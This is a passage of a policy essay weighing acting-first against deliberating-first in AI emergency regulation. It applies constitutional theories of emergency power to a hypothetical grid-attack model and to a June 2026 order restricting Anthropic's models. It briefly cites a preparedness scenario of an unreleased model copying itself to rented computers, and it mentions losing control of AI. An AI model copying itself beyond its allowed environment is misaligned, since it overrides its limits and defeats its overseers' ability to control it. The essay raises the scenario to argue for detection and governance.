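Courts may have to decide which fast orders should stand. Under the traditional test, a government may use emergency powers only to return society to how it was before the crisis. Its measures must follow a severe crisis and be transparent, temporary, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. In *Emergency Powers for Good*, law professors Chachko and Linos (2024) argue that this test fits modern emergencies badly, because governments also use emergencies to make lasting changes. Such measures can't be proportionate to the aim of restoring the past, but Chachko and Linos think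 courts should sometimes uphold them.

Chachko and Linos keep the requirements of a severe crisis, transparency and a time limit. They replace necessity and proportionality with a requirement of broad political consensus, and they strengthen the rule against discrimination so that it also protects groups such as isolated communities. They intend the test for stable democracies with strong courts. They are more cautious here than Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, well-known defenders of wide executive discretion in emergencies.

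In their examples, President Trump's border wall fails the test because Congress voted against it twice, and President Biden's student loan forgiveness fails because no one in the opposing party supported it. President Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes because Democratic leaders and the president-elect backed it. Next Generation EU, the European Union's large stimulus programme during the COVID-19 pandemic, also passes.

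Kevin Schmidt and Thomas Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, reply that fear produces a "mirage of consensus". In a crisis, people support measures they would otherwise distrust, critics keep quiet, and a transformative measure then outlives the agreement behind it. They also dispute the main American example, because the Senate had already voted down a rescue for carmakers and Congress had set aside the money for financial institutions. They argue that a government with real consensus can pass a law.

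Chachko and Linos replied in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* that their critics had overlooked the stronger rule against discrimination, which even a popular measure must satisfy. They also noted that the time limit guards against consensus born of fear, and that the test guides courts in deciding what to strike down and doesn't license presidents to do as they like. Bipartisan support for the car rescue merely "puts a thumb on the scale" in its favour.

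Schmidt and Kimbrell make the stronger argument about the car rescue. It's hard to see why a vote in Congress should count heavily against the wall but not against the rescue. The European example is stronger, because the EU's measures needed the support of most or all of 27 governments from across the political spectrum. But Arribas (2025) writes in *Regulating European Emergency Powers* that the emergency article the EU used bypasses the European Parliament, and that the treaties contain no general framework of checks on emergency powers like those in most national constitutions. Leino-Sandberg and Ruffert, in *Next Generation EU and Its Constitutional Ramifications*, deny that the programme was a crisis measure. In their view, it permanently changes how lawyers read EU law, and agreement among large states and leading institutions isn't enough to set aside basic treaty principles. A time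 limit on the spending wouldn't answer that objection.

The theory offers little support for acting first on AI. Chachko and Linos require a severe crisis to have happened already, but the irreversibility argument is for acting before one. The June letter would probably fail either test because the government kept it secret. A lasting system of government approval for new models would be transformative, so it would need clear support from the opposition, and a president with that much support could probably get a statute passed.

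### Inaction as a choice that nobody voted for

The demand for consent can also be an argument against waiting. If the government does nothing, AI companies decide what to build, when to release it and how much risk everyone else will bear. In *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters’ views on AI, robotics technology*, Sanders says that in a democracy "these transformational decisions must be made by all Americans". An opinion article in The Progressive similarly objects that twelve leading developers published safety frameworks in 2025 "without public input or democratic mandate".

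One reply is that people in a free society don't need the public's permission to start a business or publish software, and the government has to justify restricting them. That is a good presumption for activities that mostly affect the people who choose them. It's much weaker for a company that exposes millions of strangers to a serious danger, which is why governments license nuclear plants before they open. A legislature that knows about the danger and does nothing has also made a decision, and voters can at least hold it responsible for that.

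Because the companies have no mandate, waiting loses the advantage it seemed to have. But that doesn't give a mandate to a minister acting alone, so the comparison is between two unauthorised choices. An official is usually easier to remove than the head of a private company, but can also bind every company at once.

Fast government action can also end up serving a company. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts reports that Amazon's chief executive took his researchers' findings about Anthropic's model to the Treasury Secretary about a day before the June order. It remains unclear whether anyone independent had checked the findings. Rasser objects to a system in which "private, unvalidated corporate claims dictate public outcomes", whether or not the claims are true.

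### When should the argument apply?

The main objection to acting first is that anyone can claim urgency and few people can check. The argument for acting first justifies a restriction whenever the chance that it prevents a catastrophe, multiplied by the loss from that catastrophe, is greater than the harm the restriction does. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a restriction with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it would save 8,000 lives on average, which would justify it even if it did great harm. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely, so an official could defend almost any order by choosing a suitable number.

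Some of the people raising the alarm have a personal stake in the industry. Sanders planned to cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's Alexandr Wang among his witnesses, according to Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that leading AI companies may want a slowdown because they are burning through money, and ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. A financial motive is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't make the warnings false, and many of the scientists who share them don't run AI companies.

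Barnett argues that governments should act early because there may be no visible sign before the point of no return. If he is right, the absence of such a sign can never show that it's too early to act. That reasoning may be tolerable for tracking chips, but it would give officials a permanent excuse for harsher measures.

The act-first argument therefore needs a rule that officials can fail. A reasonable one would let an executive act without a new vote only if:

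- the harm is specific, and waiting would make it irreversible;
- even a hurried law would come too late;
- someone independent of the government and of rival companies has tested the evidence;
- the restriction covers all comparable models and has a sunset clause, so that it expires unless the legislature renews it.

Suppose a company is two days from publishing the weights of a model that independent testers have found can run cyberattacks by itself. An order to delay publication for a month could meet all four conditions. The June order meets them much less well, because it covered only one company's models and was not based on published findings. Waiting was also less dangerous in that case because Anthropic could still withdraw Fable later, although the harm from any attack in the meantime would have been permanent.

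Somebody also has to be ready to apply the rule. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that states need to decide who will act and with what authority well before a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Its example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers raises the questions of who would detect this, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers that agency would need. Rasser wants Congress to create a permanent agency for such cases, with emergency remedies and protection against capture by industry.

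Barnett could still object that proof of danger may come too late. That is a serious worry for research inside AI companies, because much of the evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development exists only there. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report this evidence in a standard form, and Barnett recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents. A reporting rule is less burdensome than a shutdown, and a legislature can repeal it if the reports prove useless. Without those reports, officials would often be unable to show that a harsher order was justified.

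## The case for deliberating first

People who want governments to deliberate before they regulate AI give four main reasons: citizens have a right to a say, wide scrutiny finds errors, officials can abuse emergency powers, and people are more willing to obey rules they think are fair. Writers often treat these as a single concern, although a measure can address one and not the others. A panel of independent scientists might catch officials' mistakes without giving the public a say. A vote in Congress would give the public a say but could still hand the president unlimited power.

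### A right to a say

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could agree to it through open argument in a lawmaking process that is itself set up by law. Citizens can then see the rules they have to obey as ones they made themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that he expected citizens to argue in public, their opinions to reach parliament, and parliament to turn some of those opinions into law. On this view, the public needs a chance to argue about AI rules before its representatives vote, but it doesn't need a referendum on every AI model.

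Habermas requires an actual legislative process for statutes, so an official's guess about what citizens would say isn't enough. Without that requirement, an official could use the word "could" to argue that everyone could agree to stop a model that might black out a city, so there is no need to spend months asking them. Critics have noticed a similar gap in Habermas's moral theory. Nobody can hold a real discussion with everyone a rule affects, so he lets participants argue on behalf of absent people, and it's hard to say how that differs from one person imagining the whole discussion.

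In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people will always disagree about justice, so a society can visibly treat them as equals only if each has an equal say in settling their differences. Much of AI policy involves disagreements of this kind. Two people may both believe that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about whether faster medical research is worth that risk, and technical expertise can't settle that for them.

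Christiano also describes disregarding a democratic law as "treating myself like a god or the others like children" (quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Judgments of Superiority*, 2016). The charge also seems to apply to an official who bypasses the legislature. But an official who has seen classified test results may claim only to know more than other people, not to have better judgement. That is a reasonable excuse for a first order, but it no longer holds once the official has had time to show the evidence to elected representatives.

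Arguments from equality don't depend on voters deciding well, and the philosopher David Estlund counts this as an advantage. In an emergency it is also their main weakness, because an equal say in a decision to wait is of little use to someone who dies as a result. Christiano's view of courts suggests a compromise. He thinks a court may rightly strike down a law that clearly violates basic rights, but that it would have been better if the assembly had decided properly. Similarly, even a justified emergency order lacks something that a vote would have given it, so the government should hold a vote as soon as it can.

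A vote in Congress would still have left out many people affected by the June 12 letter, which barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models. Habermas's general principle covers everyone a rule may affect, but his principle for statutes covers only citizens.

### Does wider scrutiny find more errors?

The knowledge argument would apply even if nobody had a right to a say. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that large, inclusive groups can decide better than a few able people because their members think differently from one another. She relies on the work of Lu Hong and Scott Page, who modelled groups looking for the best solution to a problem. Each member has a few methods for improving on the current answer, and the search ends when nobody's methods help any more. The best individual problem-solvers tend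 to use similar methods, so they get stuck on the same answers. A random group from the same pool has more varied methods and typically finds a better solution.

Government security experts might all ask how much damage an attacker could do with a new model. A hospital's IT manager would ask what happens to defenders who lose access to it, and a rival developer might ask whether older models can do the same things. That last question mattered in June, when Anthropic's best objection to the Commerce letter was its finding that several weaker models could spot the same vulnerabilities. Outside researchers could probably have checked this finding within days if officials had told them what to test.

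*Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) points out that Landemore's case depends heavily on Hong and Page's studies. Scholars dispute both Hong and Page's theorem and its use in politics. One difficulty is that the model assumes everyone can recognise a better answer once somebody proposes it, but people can't do that with a new AI safeguard unless they have test results.

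An older argument for majority rule has a similar weakness. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large enough group will almost certainly be right. With 1,001 voters who each have a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority is wrong just as often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* lists "segmented" information, where some parts of society have the relevant facts and others don't, among the objections to the theorem.

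Developers hold most of the test results on frontier AI, and security agencies classify many of their own. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on presidential power, Alan Rozenshtein (2025) uses law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" to describe AI in national security. Even an AI system's designers can't fully explain what it does, and official secrecy hides how the government uses it. Congress depends on the executive for the information it needs to oversee the executive. Under these conditions, a committee could hold a year of hearings and learn very little about the danger.

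Deliberation is more useful for questions that don't depend on secret information, such as who would lose access to a model, what they use it for, and whether an order treats competitors alike. The philosopher John Dewey made a version of this point in the 1920s when he argued that even experts who know how to solve a problem need the public to tell them where the problems are. But to judge the danger, a legislature needs tests and disclosure more than time. In *The End of the AI Binary*, Kevin Frazier (2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's simulations as evidence that governments can learn what models can do. Frazier, who directs an AI and law programme at the University of Texas, wants Congress to give CAISI much more money and staff for similar work.

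### Emergency power over AI

American experience gives people good reason to distrust claims of urgency. Law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin write in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026) that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" for presidents. President Trump's border wall is a clear example. When he declared an emergency to fund it in 2019, unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low and Congress had repeatedly refused him the money, according to Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025). Trump said at the time, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster."

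Rozenshtein expects AI to make such abuses easier. In the past, the main limit on emergency powers was that emergencies were rare and ended. AI could give foreign attackers a lasting advantage over defenders, which would let presidents claim that the emergency never ends. Rozenshtein imagines an attack on the power grid, after which the president orders AI systems to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place and the next president inherits it. The United States already has more than 40 national emergencies in force.

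Rozenshtein also thinks AI could remove an informal check on presidents. Civil servants have always been able to delay or quietly resist orders, partly because no president can follow what millions of employees are doing. A model trained on the president's speeches and past decisions could screen every memo for signs of resistance. In an early example he cites, the administration used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal workers' replies to an email that urged them to accept new conditions or resign. If he's right, future emergencies may be more dangerous than past ones suggest.

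Still, the danger of abuse is a reason for limits more than for delay. Rozenshtein's examples include powers that Congress voted for. Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War law. Congress authorised military force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and presidents were still relying on that vote two decades later. With more time, Congress might have drafted the authorisation more narrowly, but it could have added an expiry date even in those three days.

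Another objection is that officials may invoke emergency powers before there is an emergency. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of catastrophic AI could make this normal at the state and federal levels. The act-first side has a strong reply, since a power that officials can use only after a catastrophe won't prevent one. But prevention doesn't have to rest on emergency powers. Governments license nuclear plants under ordinary statutes and could license frontier models the same way.

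### Fair procedure and compliance

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and about half of them again a year later, about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting. Those who regarded the authorities as legitimate reported obeying the law more often, and fear of punishment had less influence than legitimacy. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether police and courts had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted. The study relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, so it can't fully separate obeying the law from wanting to seem law-abiding.

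Tyler's claim is about what people do rather than what they ought to do. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff describes the common moral view that citizens have a duty to obey at least some democratic laws because everyone had an equal say in making them. Tyler could be right even if no such duty exists. His findings also imply, uncomfortably, that a government might win obedience with a procedure that only looks fair.

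Findings about Chicago motorists may not apply well to AI companies. Only a few firms train frontier models, and a government can watch them closely. Anthropic obeyed the June letter within hours despite receiving no notice or specific reasons, so an unfair procedure didn't stop the order from working.

Fairness probably matters more when the government needs help it can't easily compel. Officials often depend on developers to tell them about dangerous test results. A company that expects a sudden shutdown for reporting such results has a reason to test less or keep quiet. Small developers who publish model weights are also harder to watch than Anthropic, and they can move abroad. The pandemic is a closer parallel for rules that need whole populations to cooperate.

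### Better rules or no rules?

People who ask for more time want it for very different reasons. Lisa Poggiali (2025), in *Solidarity, Not Speed, for AI Governance*, defends "strategic slowness" as a way for democracies to consult and include people. She works for the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, which had just started an advisory group to bring together AI experts and election authorities from countries such as Kenya, Taiwan and Ukraine. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hosted the group's launch and published her article, but Carnegie itself takes no position.

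Poggiali's model is the World Wide Web Consortium, in which companies, engineers and governments worked out open standards for the web. It is a good example of the rules that patient negotiation can produce. But when a web standard is late, the main effect is that some pages don't load properly for a while, so the example is weak evidence about cases where delay could be catastrophic. She mainly criticizes technology companies and authoritarian governments that use speed to escape accountability, rather than health-and-safety officials who need to act quickly.

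Frazier also wants binding rules, at least from Congress. A month before the June letter, he argued that the president had no legal basis for vetting models before release, and that Congress's failure to act was "not an invitation for a presidential response". He called for a law making vetting mandatory, with sunset clauses and regular reviews to keep the law from relying on outdated ideas about the threat. He is much less open to rules from the states. He and Thierer complain in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that a few large states are imposing costly regulations on the whole country.

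Others want Congress to do relatively little. Londono, at the libertarian Cato Institute, sees a likely presidential veto as an opportunity for light-touch rules. That position is legitimate, but its supporters lose much less from delay than people who want strict rules and are waiting for better ones.

The fight over state laws shows how a call for patience can turn into a call for no rules. Some Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from regulating AI, although Congress had passed no comparable law. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) objects that this would block the only governments able to act. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the ban, and the Senate rejected it almost unanimously, but supporters soon tried again.

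Slow processes give lobbyists more time too. According to an essay in New Humanist, four in five Americans supported a 2024 California bill to regulate the largest AI models, but lobbying by OpenAI and industry groups helped to kill it. A fair test of someone who asks for delay is whether they will name a date for a decision and accept some protection until then. Someone who refuses both is arguing against regulation and should defend that position directly.

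### Urgency and the record of panic

The obvious reply to all four arguments is that even a perfect process is worthless if it ends too late. Yoshua Bengio told New Humanist that the world had decades to respond to climate change but may not get as long with AI. He, Geoffrey Hinton and others have called for expert agencies "with the authority to act swiftly". A catastrophe that killed or disempowered everyone would leave nobody with a say, so even someone who cares only about the right to participate has a reason to prevent it.

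In the 1960s, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that the more people have to agree to a decision, the less likely it is that others will harm you against your will, but the longer agreement takes. A sensible procedure minimizes the total of this expected harm and the time and effort spent reaching agreement. Fewer people should therefore have to agree when a tight deadline makes bargaining harder, but more should when an intrusive measure can do greater harm to those left out. Emergency orders on AI tend to be both urgent and intrusive.

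Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the median forecast for the dangerous model's arrival is two years. Waiting a month then carries about a 3% risk that the model arrives before the rule is in place. Suppose also that a month of scrutiny cuts the chance of a badly mistaken rule by 15 percentage points. In this simplified case, waiting is worthwhile only if the mistake would do at least a fifth as much harm as the model.

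If the model could kill millions of people, that is a strong reason to act quickly, but also a reason to check the rule first, because a mistaken rule might fail to stop the model and be as bad as having no rule. The benefits of scrutiny probably shrink over time, because people tend to spot the worst errors first. On these numbers, a few weeks of serious scrutiny is therefore better than either an immediate order or two years of hearings.

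Policies made in a panic have also gone wrong, though some of the usual examples are weak. *Beware of panic policies* (Frazier, 2026) describes a proposal by American paediatricians in November 2001 to require a separate airline seat for every infant. Parents who had to pay for another ticket might have driven instead, which is far more dangerous. Even if nobody had switched to driving and a seat had cost only $20 per round trip, the rule would have cost about $4.3 million for each year of life it saved. The Federal Aviation Administration rejected it. Frazier's other example is a proposal for safer school buses that would have raised their price by 25%, so districts might have been able to afford fewer of them.

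The infant-seat case is good evidence that a frightened public can support a harmful safety rule. But a specialist agency and a few sceptical doctors caught the error, so the case supports careful analysis more than it supports public deliberation.

The internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War is a much stronger example. President Roosevelt authorised it by executive order ten weeks after Pearl Harbor, and the Supreme Court upheld the policy in *Korematsu*, one of the cases Rozenshtein cites to show how readily courts defer in emergencies. More than 100,000 people lost their freedom, and many lost their homes and businesses. The order was legally easy to revoke, and Congress apologised in 1988, but no later government could restore what these people had lost.

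### If only weeks were available

Suppose a government learns that a company will release a dangerous model in three weeks. Each argument for deliberation would still ask for something:

- **Rights:** Elected representatives should vote on a short, narrow measure. If they can't meet in time, the government should publish its order and hold a vote soon afterwards. A mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot, could advise them but couldn't replace the vote.
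- **Knowledge:** The developer and at least one independent team should see the evidence and try to refute it, in secret if necessary.
- **Power:** The order should expire on a fixed date, apply to all comparable models, and allow a court or legislature to end it early.
- **Compliance:** The company should get specific reasons and a chance to reply before the order takes effect. If advance warning would let it publish the model's weights, the hearing should come immediately afterwards.

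American reform proposals concentrate on expiry dates. The Cato Institute wants new emergency declarations to lapse after 20 days unless Congress approves them. The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Kevin Schmidt supports in *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, would allow 30 days. It passed committees in both chambers in 2024 with only one vote against but didn't become law. Rozenshtein suggests 30 or 60 days and points out that a president could veto any such limit.

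None of these limits would have helped Anthropic in June. The restrictions lasted 18 days, so they ended before Congress would have had to vote. Commerce also appears to have used ordinary export-control law, which doesn't require an emergency declaration. For an order that short, a hearing in the first two days would have been far more useful than a vote in the fourth week.

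## Constitutional theories of emergency government applied to AI

Legal theorists have argued for centuries about who may issue an emergency order, when it must end and what should happen if it was a mistake. They mostly had wars, rebellions and terrorist attacks in mind. Kim Lane Scheppele's *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides these theorists into legalists, who want the law to provide for emergencies and to limit what governments do in them, and extralegalists, who think a grave enough crisis calls for action outside the law.

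A hypothetical case shows how much the theories differ. A company plans to release a model in ten days. A government agency has tested the model on a simulated power grid and believes attackers could use it to black out several cities. The company's engineers reply that the simulation left out defences that real utilities have, and outside experts are split. The agency wants to block the release. The agency is wrong if the model could not have disabled a real grid.

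### Roman dictators and Rossiter's criteria

In the Roman Republic, a dictator was a lawful emergency official, as the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman describes in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, Rome's ordinary chief executives, appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so the consuls had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator had vast military and police powers, but the Senate still controlled the money. He had to leave office within six months, and nobody could renew his term.

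Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and Ackerman reports that none broke the six-month rule. But the rules worked only as long as powerful men were willing to follow them, and that record leaves out Sulla and Julius Caesar, who revived the title in the first century BC without the old limits.

In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter took Rome as a model and studied emergency rule in Germany, France, Britain and the United States. He proposed eleven criteria for emergency rule, including that the people who will hold emergency power should decide neither when it begins nor when it ends. The government should plan how emergency rule will end before it starts, go no further than the crisis requires, and adopt nothing permanent. Afterwards, the country should return as fully as possible to its previous state.

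Rossiter's separation of roles is useful when the evidence is disputed. The agency that built the grid simulation will probably trust it more than anyone else does, so it shouldn't also decide whether there is an emergency. Congress, or an official with no ties to the agency or the company, could decide instead. In June 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department decided that Anthropic's models were a danger, wrote the order and chose when to lift it.

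### Locke, Schmitt and Gross on acting outside the law

John Locke thought no set of laws could cover every emergency. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he defended "prerogative", a ruler's power to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". He argued that legislatures aren't always in session and are too large and slow for some decisions. For example, he thought an official could pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door from spreading.

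The company in the power-grid case may be as innocent as the owner of that house. Locke would let the president block the release, and he offers the company no legal remedy if the president makes an honest mistake. The people can have the legislature narrow the power if they think the ruler has used it badly. If a ruler persistently abuses it, they have no judge on earth to appeal to and may have to resist. But the neighbours in Locke's example can tell whether the official acted reasonably because everyone can see the fire, while few people could judge a decision based on a contested computer simulation.

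Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, drew a much more radical conclusion. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the line "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", which Ackerman quotes. Schmitt argued that no law can specify in advance when an emergency exists or what it will take to end it. Somebody has to decide, and in his view whoever does holds the real power in the state, even if the constitution assigns it to someone else.

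Schmitt's theory gives almost no guidance about the model. Under it, whoever can enforce the order decides, for as long as they like, and no legal body can find that they were wrong. Schmitt's observation that general rules can't cover every emergency is fair, because no statute could list every way that a model might threaten a power grid. But a statute can still constrain the decision by requiring a second opinion, a public vote or a deadline. Schmitt's question about who decides may also have an unwelcome answer, because if only the company can run the tests that would settle the dispute, it has much of the power that he attributed to the sovereign.

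The law professor Oren Gross wants to keep emergency action outside the law so that it doesn't corrupt the law. Under his model, officials who think the law forbids a necessary response may break it, but they must admit it openly. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify what they did. A legislature might pass an act protecting them from lawsuits or leave them to face the courts. In the abstract of *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Gross explains that officials can't be sure of ratification, and that this uncertainty makes breaking the law riskier for them.

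Ackerman objects that lawlessness may escalate once officials treat it as a virtue. After a terrorist attack, they could stoke public fear and win approval for almost anything. With AI, the danger may instead be public indifference. A blocked model leaves no visible damage, so voters may not care enough to examine the decision, and an official who broke the law needlessly may escape much notice.

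Gross's model also has a practical problem, because the company has no duty to obey an illegal order. The agency would have to persuade it or physically seize its servers. Persuasion might be enough, since OpenAI delayed a release in June at the government's request, without a legal order. But a company that can refuse has a good deal of control over whether the emergency measure happens.

What Gross asks of officials is candour, which the unpublished June letter clearly lacked.

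### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman wrote after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and expected more. Traditional emergency powers rest on what he calls the existential rationale, that an invasion or a coup threatens the state itself, so the government may need to do almost anything. He thought terrorism was different because even an attack that killed millions would not put terrorists in charge of the government. Its main political effect would be panic, and the government would need to reassure people that it was acting to prevent a second strike. He feared that such a government would be too strong in the long run, so he designed a temporary regime to prevent this.

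The president could act alone for a week if the legislature was in session, and for two weeks at most if it wasn't. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would take 60% of the votes, two more months would take 70%, and every later extension would take 80%. If the majority's extension lasted two months, the 80% requirement would begin a little over six months after the president first acted. From then on, 21 of the 100 US senators could end the emergency by voting against an extension.

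The rising threshold changes behaviour well before the required majority reaches 80%. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers carefully. Legislators who voted for the emergency while people were frightened can later vote to end it without looking weak. Ackerman also wanted the opposition to control the committees that oversee the emergency, because a government that has made mistakes will be tempted to hide them.

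For the power-grid case, he would let the president delay the release for a week while Congress examined the evidence. Opposition members would see the simulation results, which would help when the government and the company disagree about them. If the agency was wrong, the order would probably lose its majority within months.

Ackerman also proposed full compensation for innocent people whom the government detains. By analogy, a government that blocked a harmless model might have to pay the company for its losses. The bill could be large enough to discourage officials from issuing necessary orders. But compensation would also make officials check their evidence and give developers less reason to hide worrying test results.

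### The legislative model

In *The Law of the Exception*, Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004) contrast constitutional emergency powers with a model that stable democracies use much more often. Under this model, the legislature passes an ordinary statute that gives the executive special powers, usually for a limited time. The constitution stays in force, the legislature can change or withdraw the powers, and courts can review how officials use them.

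Under this model, the answer to the power-grid case depends on which statutes exist. If Congress has already specified when an agency may delay a release, the agency applies that law, and a court can overturn the delay order if the evidence is insufficient. If not, Congress has ten days to pass a law. If it doesn't, officials have to look for an older law that might apply, as they apparently did in June.

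Because an emergency statute looks like any other law, it can also outlast the danger. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after September 11, is the usual American example. The legislative model gives a fast measure more democratic legitimacy than a presidential order has, but it can make the measure harder to repeal.

### Posner and Vermeule against Dyzenhaus

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule would leave most decisions in an emergency to the president. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that governments always trade some liberty for security and that an emergency changes how much of each is worth having. Presidents are better than judges and legislators at moving fast and acting on secret information, and Posner and Vermeule see no reason to think that judges would correct more errors than they caused. They therefore want courts to defer to the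 president until the emergency is over.

Their later book, *The Executive Unbound* (2011), argues that presidents are still restrained, but more by elections and public opinion than by statutes. A president who wants people to believe a warning can show good faith, for instance by appointing members of the other party or publishing evidence. In the power-grid case, the president might invite an independent laboratory to repeat the simulation. No court would require this, but if the president refused, the public might not trust the next warning.

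The case for deferring to the government is weaker for AI than for terrorism because the government may not know more than everyone else. Intelligence agencies are usually the only ones who can judge a report about a terrorist cell. An AI developer knows much about its model that the government doesn't, and utilities know more about their own defences than either. A judge may still be poorly equipped to weigh the competing claims, but a hearing would at least let developers and utilities present their evidence.

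David Dyzenhaus, a professor of law and philosophy at the University of Toronto, argues that law need not give way in an emergency. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he distinguishes a "black hole", where officials act with no legal limits, from a "grey hole", where limits exist but are too weak to stop officials from doing what they want. He considers grey holes more dangerous because they make arbitrary power look lawful. In his view, even when a statute permits an order, the rule of law requires officials to give reasons that someone independent can test.

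Dyzenhaus is interested in institutions built to handle secret evidence, such as a British immigration tribunal in which security-cleared lawyers can challenge it. A similar body could hear from the agency and the company within days and have experts look at the simulation, so his approach doesn't require an open trial that would teach attackers how to shut down a grid. The June letter looks quite close to a grey hole on his definition, because it probably had a legal basis but gave Anthropic no hearing.

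Vermeule has replied that grey holes are inevitable, because courts apply flexible standards such as "reasonable", and judges will always apply them more gently in a crisis. The wartime record of American courts gives him a good deal of support. But a tribunal can be useful even if it rarely overrules the government, because an agency that knows outside experts will look at its simulation next week is likely to run it more carefully.

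### Eight answers to the power-grid case

The answers below adapt each theory to a problem that its author did not consider.

| Theory | Who decides | For how long | Who reviews | If the agency was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome and Rossiter | An official whom someone else appoints | Six months at most | Ordinary institutions, afterwards | The order ends with the term, and officials answer for it |
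| Locke | The president | While the public good requires it | The people and the legislature | The legislature may narrow the power |
| Schmitt | Whoever can enforce the order | No limit | Nobody | No legal consequence |
| Gross | An official who admits to breaking the law | Until the public responds | Voters, the legislature and courts | The official may face dismissal, lawsuits or prosecution |
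| Ackerman | The president, then Congress | A week or two, then extensions with rising majorities | Congress, with help from courts | The order lapses, and the government may owe compensation |
| Ferejohn and Pasquino | The agency, under a statute | Whatever the statute allows | Congress and courts | A court overturns the order, or Congress changes the law |
| Posner and Vermeule | The president | While the president thinks it necessary | Mostly voters | The president loses support |
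| Dyzenhaus | The agency, under a statute and with reasons | While the reasons hold up | An independent tribunal | The tribunal lifts the order |

The last column covers a needless order. Officials could also make the opposite mistake and let the release go ahead when the model really can disable a grid. The theories offer much less help here, because most of the theorists were worried about governments that do too much. Lawsuits and elections may punish officials who did nothing, but only after the blackout.

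### Where AI strains the theories

All of these theories assume some disruption, usually one that has already begun. Ackerman assumes that an attack has shaken the public, and much of his design is meant to stop politicians from exploiting the panic. Before a model's release there may be no panic, and the government has to persuade people that there is a danger. The existential rationale doesn't fit the power-grid case well either, since a country can survive a blackout. It would fit better if officials feared losing control of AI altogether, but that claim would be the hardest for them to prove.

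The end of the emergency is also hard to identify. A war may end with a treaty, but blocking one model doesn't stop other companies from building equally capable ones, possibly within months. If the emergency lasts as long as somebody could build a dangerous model, it may never end. Rossiter's return to the previous state of affairs would then be impossible, because people would still know how to build such a model.

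A narrower definition of the emergency would help. The danger in the power-grid case comes partly from the model and partly from weaknesses in the grid. An order could last until utilities have fixed the weaknesses the tests revealed, or until a fixed deadline if they are slow. A government can check whether a utility has installed a repair, but it can't really check whether AI has stopped being dangerous. This approach works for a specific flaw, but not for a model that finds new flaws faster than utilities can repair them.

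Emergency powers traditionally direct the state's own forces. A Roman dictator commanded soldiers and got most of his information from state officials. With AI, private companies hold the model, the computers it runs on and many of the test results. The government may need one company's help to enforce an order and another's to judge the evidence, and that second company may be a competitor that gains from the order. This possible conflict of interest made Amazon's role in the June shutdown awkward. Roman consuls could not appoint themselves dictator, but no comparable rule keeps a competitor from supplying the evidence for an emergency.

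The hardest problem is probably that emergencies would recur. Suppose five companies each release two frontier models a year, and half of the models lead to a 60-day emergency order. If the orders never overlapped, one would be in force for 300 days of the year.

Ackerman's requirement of rising majorities would work badly if dangerous models kept appearing, however Congress counted the emergencies. If each model counted as a new emergency, the threshold would never rise above a simple majority. If all the models belonged to one emergency, delaying a model that appeared in the eighth month would require 80% support, even if it was far more dangerous than the first. Ackerman designed the system for occasional attacks and thought that no legal structure would protect civil liberties if attacks became too frequent.

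These problems existed before AI, though AI makes them worse. Scheppele wrote on the law blog Balkinization (2023) that emergencies seldom start suddenly or end neatly, and that governments in a crisis usually produce a great deal of new law. If most emergencies are like this, theories that assume a clean break and a return to normal were already describing an unusual case.

Ordinary law is better suited to a danger that recurs with every new model, because it can require tests before each release without anyone declaring a crisis. The legislative model and Dyzenhaus's demand for reasons fit such a system best. Emergency powers would still be useful for dangers the tests missed, but using them for every release would turn an exceptional measure into a licensing system without published criteria.

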